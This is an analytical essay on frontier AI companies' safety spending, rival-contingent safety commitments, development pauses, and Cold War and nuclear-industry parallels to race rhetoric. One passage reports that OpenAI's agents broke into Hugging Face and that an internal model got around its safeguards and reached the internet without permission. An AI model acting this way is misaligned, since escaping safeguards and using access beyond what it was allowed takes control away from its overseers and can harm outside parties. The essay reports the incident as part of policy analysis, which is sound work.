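| Staff | Members of safety teams | Misses safety work elsewhere, and changes when a company reorganizes |
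| Publications | Research the company makes public | Overstates safety where other research stays secret |
| Testing time | Days spent testing a model before release | Better tools can shorten a test without weakening it |
| Outside grades | Published policies and disclosures | Rewards good documents, which a company may not follow |

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer to have published the share of its computing that goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI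 itself used about 12%.

Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so the 6% figure understates the effort. For example, a team that spends a month reading a model's transcripts may use little computing. The estimate also covers only one week and depends on how employees labeled their jobs.

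Staff numbers are another measure of investment in safety, but companies rarely publish them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team said in the same month that it had grown by 37% since the start of the year. Neither figure counts engineers who build safeguards into products, and the OpenAI figure comes from someone who had left in protest.

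Publications are easier to count than spending. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a programmer collected the titles of research that companies had posted online and used a language model to estimate the probability that each was about safety. The results can't be used to rank the companies, because the Google DeepMind titles came from an index of papers and the OpenAI and Anthropic titles came from posts on the companies' websites. The write-up warns readers to discount the difference. Secrecy also biases the counts, since a developer that publishes its safety research but hides how it trains its models will seem to do little except safety. Developers may hide more as competition increases, which would raise the apparent share of safety work.

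Testing time is closest to the trade-off in the race models, since a developer that shortens its tests gives up safety for speed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months of testing for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, and the number of days doesn't measure how many dangers the shorter tests missed.

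In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict criteria explain only part of the low scores. The researchers graded the companies' commitments and did not check whether the companies kept them.

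The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct, such as what companies disclose about their tests. Its weakness is that a careful but secretive company will get a poor grade. The institute is an advocacy group, but it leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts.

| Developer | Computing for safety | Staff | Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research computing, one week of July 2026 | No comparable figure | C+ |
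| OpenAI | None known since a 2023 pledge | About 16 on AGI safety in August 2024, down from 30 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | None known | AGI safety team grew 37% in early 2024 | C |
| Meta | None known | No comparable figure | D |
| xAI | None known | No comparable figure | D |

Much of this information is one or two years old. Only Anthropic's computing figure is recent, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

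Anthropic's share offering allows a rough dollar estimate of that percentage. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the company's filing as showing that it spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year. If research took between half and three-quarters of the total, 6% of that would be 3% to 4.5% of all computing, or about $170 million to $250 million a quarter. This assumes that the July week was typical. A group of leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would fall well short of that even if its true safety effort were three times safety's share of computing.

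### Where more safety computing could come from

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take chips away from other uses. Gan, whose model of three racing labs appeared earlier, uses a related model to ask whether those chips should come from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable.

The model has one lab. At full speed, it uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These shares are assumptions, loosely based on Anthropic's figures. Safety gets 9% of the lab's research computing (5 points out of 55), more than the 6% Anthropic reported.

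The shares affect the risk in four steps:

1. Capability grows with the square root of the computing spent on it, so halving that computing slows progress to 71% of its former pace. The lab's total computing doubles every six months, which softens the delay further. A lab that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.
2. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Half of this learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
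3. The danger rises with capability, but knowledge multiplies it by e<sup>−S</sup>. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later danger.
4. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of control over AI. At full speed it is 75%, as in Gan's racing model.

Gan then limits how much customers may lose. In the main comparison, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during those 18 months.

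| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers pay, steady safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% | None |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% | None |
| Research pays, steady safety share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% | 1.2 months |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all later danger. Customers also lose less when computing is taken from them early, before models improve. A more finely adjusted schedule lowers the risk to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

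Whether a lab should take computing for safety work from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips when the lab finishes. If they can then serve customers, each month of delay deprives customers of a lot of computing, so it is better to take computing from customers now. If they would sit idle, delay does little harm and the computing should come from research. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking it from customers becomes the better choice once about 64% of computing can serve customers afterwards. Taking it from research becomes better if research uses more than 64% of computing at the outset, because trimming a large share causes less delay. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget in early 2026 on things other than paying customers, which points toward slowing capability research. That 73% includes free users and internal use, however,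 so the research share could be below 64%.

In the model, the lab nearly triples its safety share without reaching any level of capability even a day later, and the limit on safety is how much customers will give up. This bears on a common excuse for not doing more safety research, which is that a rival would overtake the developer. Gan includes a rival only as a deadline, under which no milestone may slip by more than 12 months. None of the allocations in the table comes close to that, and even a two-month lead would cover them.

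A real company would answer that customers pay for the next generation of chips, so losing them also means eventually losing the race. The model omits this effect because its total computing grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. In the model, the danger also ends once the lab finishes. If the danger instead continues at its final level, the risk under the steady customer-funded policy is about 99%. The model also separates safety research from capability research, although Gan shows that work which advances both is the hardest kind to plan for.

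Gan reads Anthropic's filing as evidence of the company's priorities. Anthropic said demand for its computing had historically exceeded supply and that it was primarily a research lab. It apparently turned away paying work to keep chips for research, which suggests it values that research above immediate revenue. Part of the research's value is that it helps the company stay ahead of rivals, but the accounts can't show whether it is thinking of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

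### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies also publish safety commitments, which are promises to test, restrict, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Several now include an exception that depends on what competitors do. The wording of these exceptions is direct evidence of which rivals a company had in mind, or at least which it was willing to name.

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety resources in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. It also set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The pledge made no exception for competition from rivals. It was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, the pledged share would fall from 20% of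 the total to 2.5% in three years.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything near the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. China did not come up publicly in the dispute.

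In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. OpenAI may relax its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. One argument for the exception is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But if every company had the same exception, a release by the least careful one could allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

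Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other relevant organizations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It let the company loosen these limits only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version replaced this with a broader exception for "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

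In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As Askayo notes, Anthropic warns in the policy that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action, and says it will publish risk reports every three to six months. The company would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

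| Text | Condition for weaker safeguards | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, July 2023 | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | A reckless actor makes catastrophe imminent | A rogue state, as an example |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Another actor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Any developer |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protections | Organizations |
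| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a risky model | Any developer |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Others continue without strong safeguards | Competing developers |

None of these texts names China. Only Anthropic's 2023 policy mentions a state, and its exception was the narrowest. Companies were invoking China freely in Washington, so they had little reason to hide it if fear of China was their main motive for loosening their promises. OpenAI published its exception a month after sending the White House a document with 33 references to China. But the exception's phrase "another frontier AI developer" covers DeepSeek as well as Google, and DeepSeek had alarmed the industry three months before OpenAI published it.

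Race rhetoric could also have weakened Anthropic's commitment indirectly if it helped to prevent federal rules, even though Anthropic wanted some of those rules. When Anthropic explained its 2026 revision, it said that governments had been slow to act on safety and that the policy environment had shifted toward competitiveness. A company that had expected regulation to bind its rivals too would find a promise to stop alone harder to keep once that regulation failed to appear.

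Legal risk is a less obvious possible explanation. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks. That makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Anthropic revised its policy the month after the California law took effect, although there is no evidence that the law was the reason. The study also found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing, and that several measured risk relative to competitors. Companies had weakened some commitments without publishing a justification, so outsiders often can't tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

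### Toward more caution

From July 2026, some companies moved the other way. The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, including Dario Amodei's, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI also responded as a company, stating that progress may "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world needs to slow it (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

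The letter did not commit any company to spending, but it showed that many employees doubted their companies could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

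Anthropic's delay in November did not, by Amodei's account. The company put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also took three related steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.
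- It began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later ones more capable.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees.

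The delay may not slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

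The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and then start the training run with better ones. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates.

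These are medians from wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. They also measure only speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given level arrives. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights could prevent a theft without changing when such AI arrives, so a three-day delay doesn't mean the safety work was worthless.

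Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

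### Comparing companies, and one company with itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have used race rhetoric at least as strongly as any other frontier developer, and they have the best available safety grades. Google has used it less and has a slightly lower grade. Race rhetoric is also less prominent at xAI, which is near the bottom with Meta. This isn't the pattern we would expect if race rhetoric lowered safety spending, because the companies that use it most would then have the worst grades.

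That is not evidence that talking about China makes a company safer. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have reason to worry both about accidents and about who builds it first. This belief would increase both safety work and race rhetoric, which could hide a harmful effect of the rhetoric. Five companies and a grade that rewards disclosure are also too little evidence to settle the question.

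Following one company over time removes some of these differences, because its founders and general outlook change slowly. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing by the spring of 2024, and about half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August. OpenAI's heaviest documented use of the China argument, its submission to the White House, came in March 2025, so it didn't cause the earlier decline in safety resources. Altman had warned officials about China as early as 2017, though, so belief in the argument could still have preceded the decline. The commercial explanation fits the dates better. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, OpenAI had a popular product to improve, and Google and Anthropic soon had competing ones.

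Anthropic's record is harder to explain by rhetoric alone. In January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies couldn't slow down because authoritarian countries would continue. A month later, the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, which fits the suspicion well. But in November he was still warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Anthropic delayed its training anyway. His view of China had changed much less than the company's behavior. Amodei attributes the delay to AI having begun to improve much faster and become more dangerous. Anthropic had also taken the lead by then, which its February policy made a condition for delay.

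Nobody can make the same comparison for spending. Anthropic has published the share of its computing that goes to safety once. It expects that share to change if companies agree to slow down, and a second figure would at least show whether it had risen or fallen.

### Two rivalries at once

Commercial competition could produce low safety spending even if China had no AI industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons. Safety research has large upfront costs, and its results help competitors who paid nothing for them. Companies competing for market share put too much of their research into whatever wins customers. An accident at one developer would also damage the reputation of the others, so each bears only part of the harm its carelessness causes.

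Amodei agrees that competition can lower safety standards, but thinks it can also raise them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Trout sees the spread of safety research to rivals as one reason companies do too little of it, while Amodei sees that spread as a main reason to do the research. Both can be right, because the spread of a discovery increases its value to the world while reducing its value to the company that paid for it.

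The two kinds of rivalry are difficult to separate because they usually rise and fall together. DeepSeek's model in January 2025 was both a Chinese advance and a cheap product that American customers could use. When Amodei defended the six-week delay as substantial, he wrote that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than 6 to 12 months. By those figures, six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over OpenAI but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China, which makes the domestic rival the more immediate threat.

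Lifland thinks China would matter more in a longer slowdown. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with Beijing. Rivalry with China may therefore limit how long every company could wait, even if it explains little about why a company spends 6% of its research computing on safety this year.

To separate the effects of the two rivalries, researchers need events that change only one of them. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips comes close, because it made computing scarcer for Chinese developers without weakening OpenAI or Google. If fear of China had been holding down safety work at American companies, their safety shares should rise in the months after the rule. If the companies were mainly worried about each other, the shares should hardly change. The test would be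 imperfect, because Anthropic delayed its training in the same month and the rule may leave more chips for American buyers. It would also need figures from several companies for several quarters before and after the rule, and the only figure so far covers one company for one week.

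## Historical comparisons: weapons makers, nuclear power and computer chips

AI companies keep most of their safety budgets and conversations with officials secret, so outsiders can rarely check the reasons for a decision. Older industries were just as secretive at the time, but governments have since declassified many Cold War estimates and budget papers, and historians have read some of the older companies' files.

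An earlier case is a useful comparison if someone invoked a foreign rival, an industry stood to gain, and open records now show how strong the rival was and who benefited. Aircraft, missiles, nuclear power and computer chips all meet these conditions. Sears's historical cases address a different question, why states neglect dangers to humanity. These comparisons can't show how often warnings about rivals are false, because warnings that proved correct are easier to forget than false ones like the missile gap.

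### Telling inflation from honest error

Threat inflation became a field of study mainly after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, suggested that officials may be inflating a threat when they make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, assume the worst on several unrelated questions at once, or demand much stronger evidence against the threat than for it.

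Scholars disagree about why countries overestimate threats from rivals. Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) blames coalitions of groups that each want something different, such as warships or tariffs. The groups support each other's demands and tell the public that national security requires the whole package. A simpler explanation is that an analyst who can't see what a rival is building, and who fears missing a real danger, has good reason to guess high even without a selfish motive.

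An estimate that proves too high is therefore not necessarily threat inflation, which depends on the evidence available at the time. There is more reason to suspect inflation when agencies with the same evidence produce different estimates that each suit their own budgets, or when an agency becomes less alarmed once it has its funding, both of which happened in the early Cold War.

### The war scare of 1948

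American aircraft makers were in trouble after the Second World War. The government had canceled contracts worth $21 billion by the end of 1945, and Time reported that the industry lost $33 million in 1947. History News Network's *Did Harry Truman Use Scare Tactics to Get the Marshall Plan Approved?* reports that some companies turned to other products, with Convair selling freezers, Douglas making aluminum rowboats and Ryan selling steel coffins.

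On March 5, 1948, shortly after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Berlin, sent a secret telegram saying he felt that war might come "with dramatic suddenness." He had previously thought war unlikely for at least ten years, and he admitted that he had no evidence for his change of mind. Eleven days later, the intelligence agencies told President Truman that they had found no reliable evidence of Soviet plans to attack within 60 days. Truman still asked Congress the next day for a military draft, universal military training and money to rebuild Europe. Two weeks later, he requested an extra $3 billion for the armed forces.

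In *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948*, published in 1993, the historian Frank Kofsky argued that Truman and his senior officials invented the danger of war, partly to rescue the aircraft industry. As History News Network recounts, he pointed to a 57% increase in money for buying aircraft and to continued US sales of combat planes and engine parts to the Soviet Union during the scare. The historian T. Michael Ruddy accepts that the administration manipulated the crisis for domestic purposes. But another historian, Robert Ferrell, thinks Truman was truly frightened, and cites a letter in which Truman told his wife that war might start within thirty days. Publishers Weekly found Kofsky's argument unconvincing in its review of the book.

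The origin of the telegram supports part of Kofsky's case. *The Formative Years* (1984), Steven Rearden's official history for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, traces the idea to General Stephen Chamberlin, the Army's intelligence chief. Chamberlin visited Clay in late February and told him the Army needed to rally Congress and the public behind a larger budget. Clay later said the Army wanted a strong message to help it bring back the draft. So at least one official did solicit a warning for use in Congress, but he wanted soldiers for the Army, and aircraft makers had little to gain from a draft.

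Truman's reluctance to spend is hard to reconcile with the theory that he staged a war scare to rescue aircraft makers. The armed services asked for $8.8 billion, and he first allowed $1.5 billion before settling on about $3 billion. Congress then added $822 million for Air Force planes to the roughly $2 billion he had requested for aircraft, and the House of Representatives passed its version by 343 votes to 3. Truman signed the law but announced that he would not use the extra money immediately, because he feared inflation and deficits. But Rearden also reports that the military chiefs wanted part of the new money to go first to "rehabilitating the aircraft industry," so the companies' condition mattered to the Pentagon.

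The companies had been campaigning since the war. *Air Power Is Peace Power* (1996), a study of the campaign, notes that their trade association spent half of its 1947 budget on public relations and hired the firm Hill and Knowlton, which worked with groups such as the American Legion, a veterans' organization. The study concludes that world events, domestic politics and people's existing feelings about airplanes and atomic weapons influenced opinion more than the campaign did. But the campaign brought together groups that wanted more air power, in a coalition similar to those Snyder describes, and helped to make air power seem an acceptable answer to problems of defense and budgets.

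*The 1948 Aircraft Year Book* (Aircraft Industries Association, 1948), the industry's own account, attributes the new orders to reports by a presidential commission in January and a congressional board on March 1. Both came before Clay's telegram, and seventeen aircraft companies had submitted statements to the commission, so the companies had helped make the case for more planes before the scare began. But the January budget had not adopted the commission's plan, and Rearden doubts that warnings about military weakness alone would have changed Truman's mind. The events in Czechoslovakia and the telegram turned an existing proposal into an order for 4,262 aircraft, enough to more than triple the industry's military output.

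In a December 1948 memo, the CIA officer who led the official review of the danger described how budgets affected the estimates (CIA, 1948). The officer wrote that Chamberlin had wanted the review to recommend the draft. The Air Force was "far more alarmist" than the others, and everyone noticed a marked change in its attitude after it got the larger force it wanted. The officer had an interest in this dispute too, because the memo argued that an independent agency such as the CIA should make these estimates. The memo also defended the Air Force against a harsher charge. *U.S. Nearly In War Through Faulty Intelligence* recounts that newspapers had just blamed a mistaken Air Force report for the spring's alarm, but the officer had never seen an Air Force estimate likely to lead the country into war.

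### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the crowd in different formations. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a total of up to 40. American analysts then raised their forecasts of Soviet production, and many people came to believe in a "bomber gap." After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, a similar fear arose about intercontinental missiles.

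The forecasts fell as the evidence improved:

| Forecast | When American intelligence made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | 1957 | 400–600 |
| Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | 1958 | 100–200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 | February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |

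The bomber figures come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which the president's son wrote while working at the White House. The missile figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which adds that even the last estimate was somewhat high. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bison heavy bombers, and the air force kept about 100 of the other type, the Bear. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two intercontinental missiles by the end of 1960. The United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

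Much of the error came from honest uncertainty. The Soviet Union was very secretive, and American analysts could not watch most of the places where it might have put missiles, so they did not treat a lack of evidence for missile sites as proof that there were none. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes how spy-plane photographs from the summer of 1956 disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the photographs could not show how many bombers it would build next, and a year later forecasts for 1960 were still very high.

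The disagreements between agencies are more suspicious. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compares their earlier estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles:

| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The agencies shared their evidence, so secret information probably doesn't explain the fourfold difference. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles and bombers that the United States bought in response, while the Army competed with it for money. When new evidence led the other agencies to cut their estimate in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and insisted on about 50 missiles, according to the estimate that the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. However, the CIA had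 no missiles to buy, and its estimates had also been far too high. Budget interests can explain the spread between agencies better than they explain the shared mistake.

Politicians used the estimates to alarm the public. In 1948, as secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington told Congress that the administration's request for planes was too small. In 1956, by then a senator who hoped to become president, he led three months of hearings in which General Curtis LeMay said that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on (Arms Control Wonk, *The Bomber Gap*, 2012). Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and the administration sped up production of the B-52 bomber. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

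The companies' influence is harder to trace. Boeing, which made the B-52, profited from the extra orders, but that does not show it caused the alarm. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, including people from industry. It also relied on a panel named after Lawrence Hyland, who ran Hughes Aircraft, a missile maker. The Arms Control Association warns that governments often seek technical judgments from companies that would profit from an alarming answer. Mügge similarly worries that officials depend on AI developers to tell them what AI can do. In the missile case, though, government agencies produced the estimates, and the best evidence of bias concerns a military service rather than a company.

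The United States did not cut its purchases in line with the lower estimates of Soviet forces. Kennedy's administration learned in its first year that the missile gap did not exist, but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The Air Force had wanted many more Minuteman missiles, so the new evidence may have limited the purchase, but the program was still larger than a Soviet force of a few missiles would have required. Once a false alarm has created budgets, factories and jobs, correcting the estimate may come too late to change the policy.

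Two mistakes from this period are easy to repeat with AI. The first is to confuse what a rival could do with what it will do. Until 1960, the Pentagon estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people compared those estimates with the number the United States planned to build. Similarly, a claim that China could train a model as good as the best American one is not a forecast that it will. The second mistake is to trust a rival's boasts. Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Chinese companies and officials may also gain from appearing closer to the lead than they are.

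### One agency to promote and regulate nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest parallel for AI safety rules because it also raised the question of how cautious a new industry could be without falling behind other countries building the same technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set up in 1946, at first controlled the technology almost completely. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors and told the AEC, which also developed nuclear weapons, to both encourage these companies and regulate their safety.

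The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had its own reasons to be lenient with the nuclear industry and did not need companies to persuade it. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), by Mazuzan and Walker, describes the agency's persistent effort to protect the public without rules so restrictive that they would slow the industry's growth. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, warned that unnecessary regulation could kill nuclear power at birth. Mazuzan and Walker wrote the book as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory role, but they say the commission placed no restrictions on their conclusions.

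Officials did talk about a race. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, argued in 1953 that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the contest for nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant at Calder Hall in 1956. That year, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield made the period's most direct appeal to the race, citing this foreign progress in support of a bill for the government to build its own power reactors. The Senate passed the bill, but the House rejected it. Few people in Congress wanted the United States to fall behind, but opponents of the bill, including the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private companies to do most of the work.

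The dispute over safety concerned the Fermi reactor, which a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more fuel than it uses. A small experimental reactor of this type had partly melted in Idaho in November 1955. In June 1956, the AEC's safety advisers wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC did not publish their letter. In August, it issued a construction permit on the condition that the companies resolve the doubts before the reactor started.

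Competition with the Soviet Union and Britain helps explain why the AEC wanted new reactors quickly, but money probably explains this permit better. The AEC was relying on private companies to pay for demonstration plants, and the Fermi group had offered to bear most of the cost of one. Refusing the permit might have discouraged other companies. The AEC could also argue that a permit to build was not a license to operate, and that further research would settle the question. But a regulator finds it harder to refuse a license after a company has spent tens of millions of dollars.

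Labor unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the permit and won in an appeals court in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, accepting the AEC's two-step procedure. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the reactor could fail in ways its designers had not prevented, though it does not prove that the advisers' particular doubts were right.

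### The liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a more basic obstacle, liability for a major accident. Private insurers would cover about $60 million per reactor, but a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the AEC had estimated that the worst accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made reactors, would not risk their whole businesses on a few plants. Congress required operators to buy the available insurance, promised another $500 million of public money for each accident, and capped their liability at the combined $560 million. That was 8% of the worst-case property damage, and taxpayers would have paid nearly nine-tenths of the $560 million.

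Congress wanted reactors soon partly because of rivalry with other countries. It offered this kind of help because private insurance was limited, and companies would have needed the help even if no other country had been building reactors. The companies could also name a specific effect of the law, since they might not build without it. AI companies are usually less specific when they say a testing rule would make the United States lose the race to China.

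The act protected companies from the cost of an accident, but it also made it harder for the AEC to hide doubts about safety. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of its sponsors, was angry about the secrecy over the Fermi reactor. The law gave the safety advisers permanent legal status, required the AEC to publish their reports on reactor applications, and required public hearings. The liability protection was meant to last ten years, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it, most recently until 2065.

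OpenAI proposed a similar trade in its 2025 submission to the White House, under which developers that worked with the government would get liability protection. The nuclear companies had a stronger case for needing that protection. AI developers already sell their models to millions of customers without a liability cap, so they would struggle to argue that the industry can't exist without one.

The AEC's double role ended in 1975, after Congress split up the agency and gave safety to a separate regulator. Critics had long argued that one agency could not both promote an industry and judge it fairly. A similar conflict could arise if the agency that reviews AI models is also responsible for making American AI dominant.

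### Why the nuclear navy was stricter

The US Navy built reactors during the same rivalry and kept much stricter safety practices. Admiral Hyman Rickover led its program, Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the AEC. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. Rickover required cautious designs, repeated inspections and long training, and personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors. The American nuclear navy has never had a reactor accident that harmed its crews or the public.

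This record complicates the usual criticism of the AEC by showing that a double role does not always produce weak rules. Rickover's office also developed a technology and policed its safety, and it had a strong interest in showing that nuclear power worked. Its rules seem to have stayed strong because it was responsible for each reactor from design to retirement. If Rickover had approved a bad valve to save six months, his office would have had to deal with it for decades.

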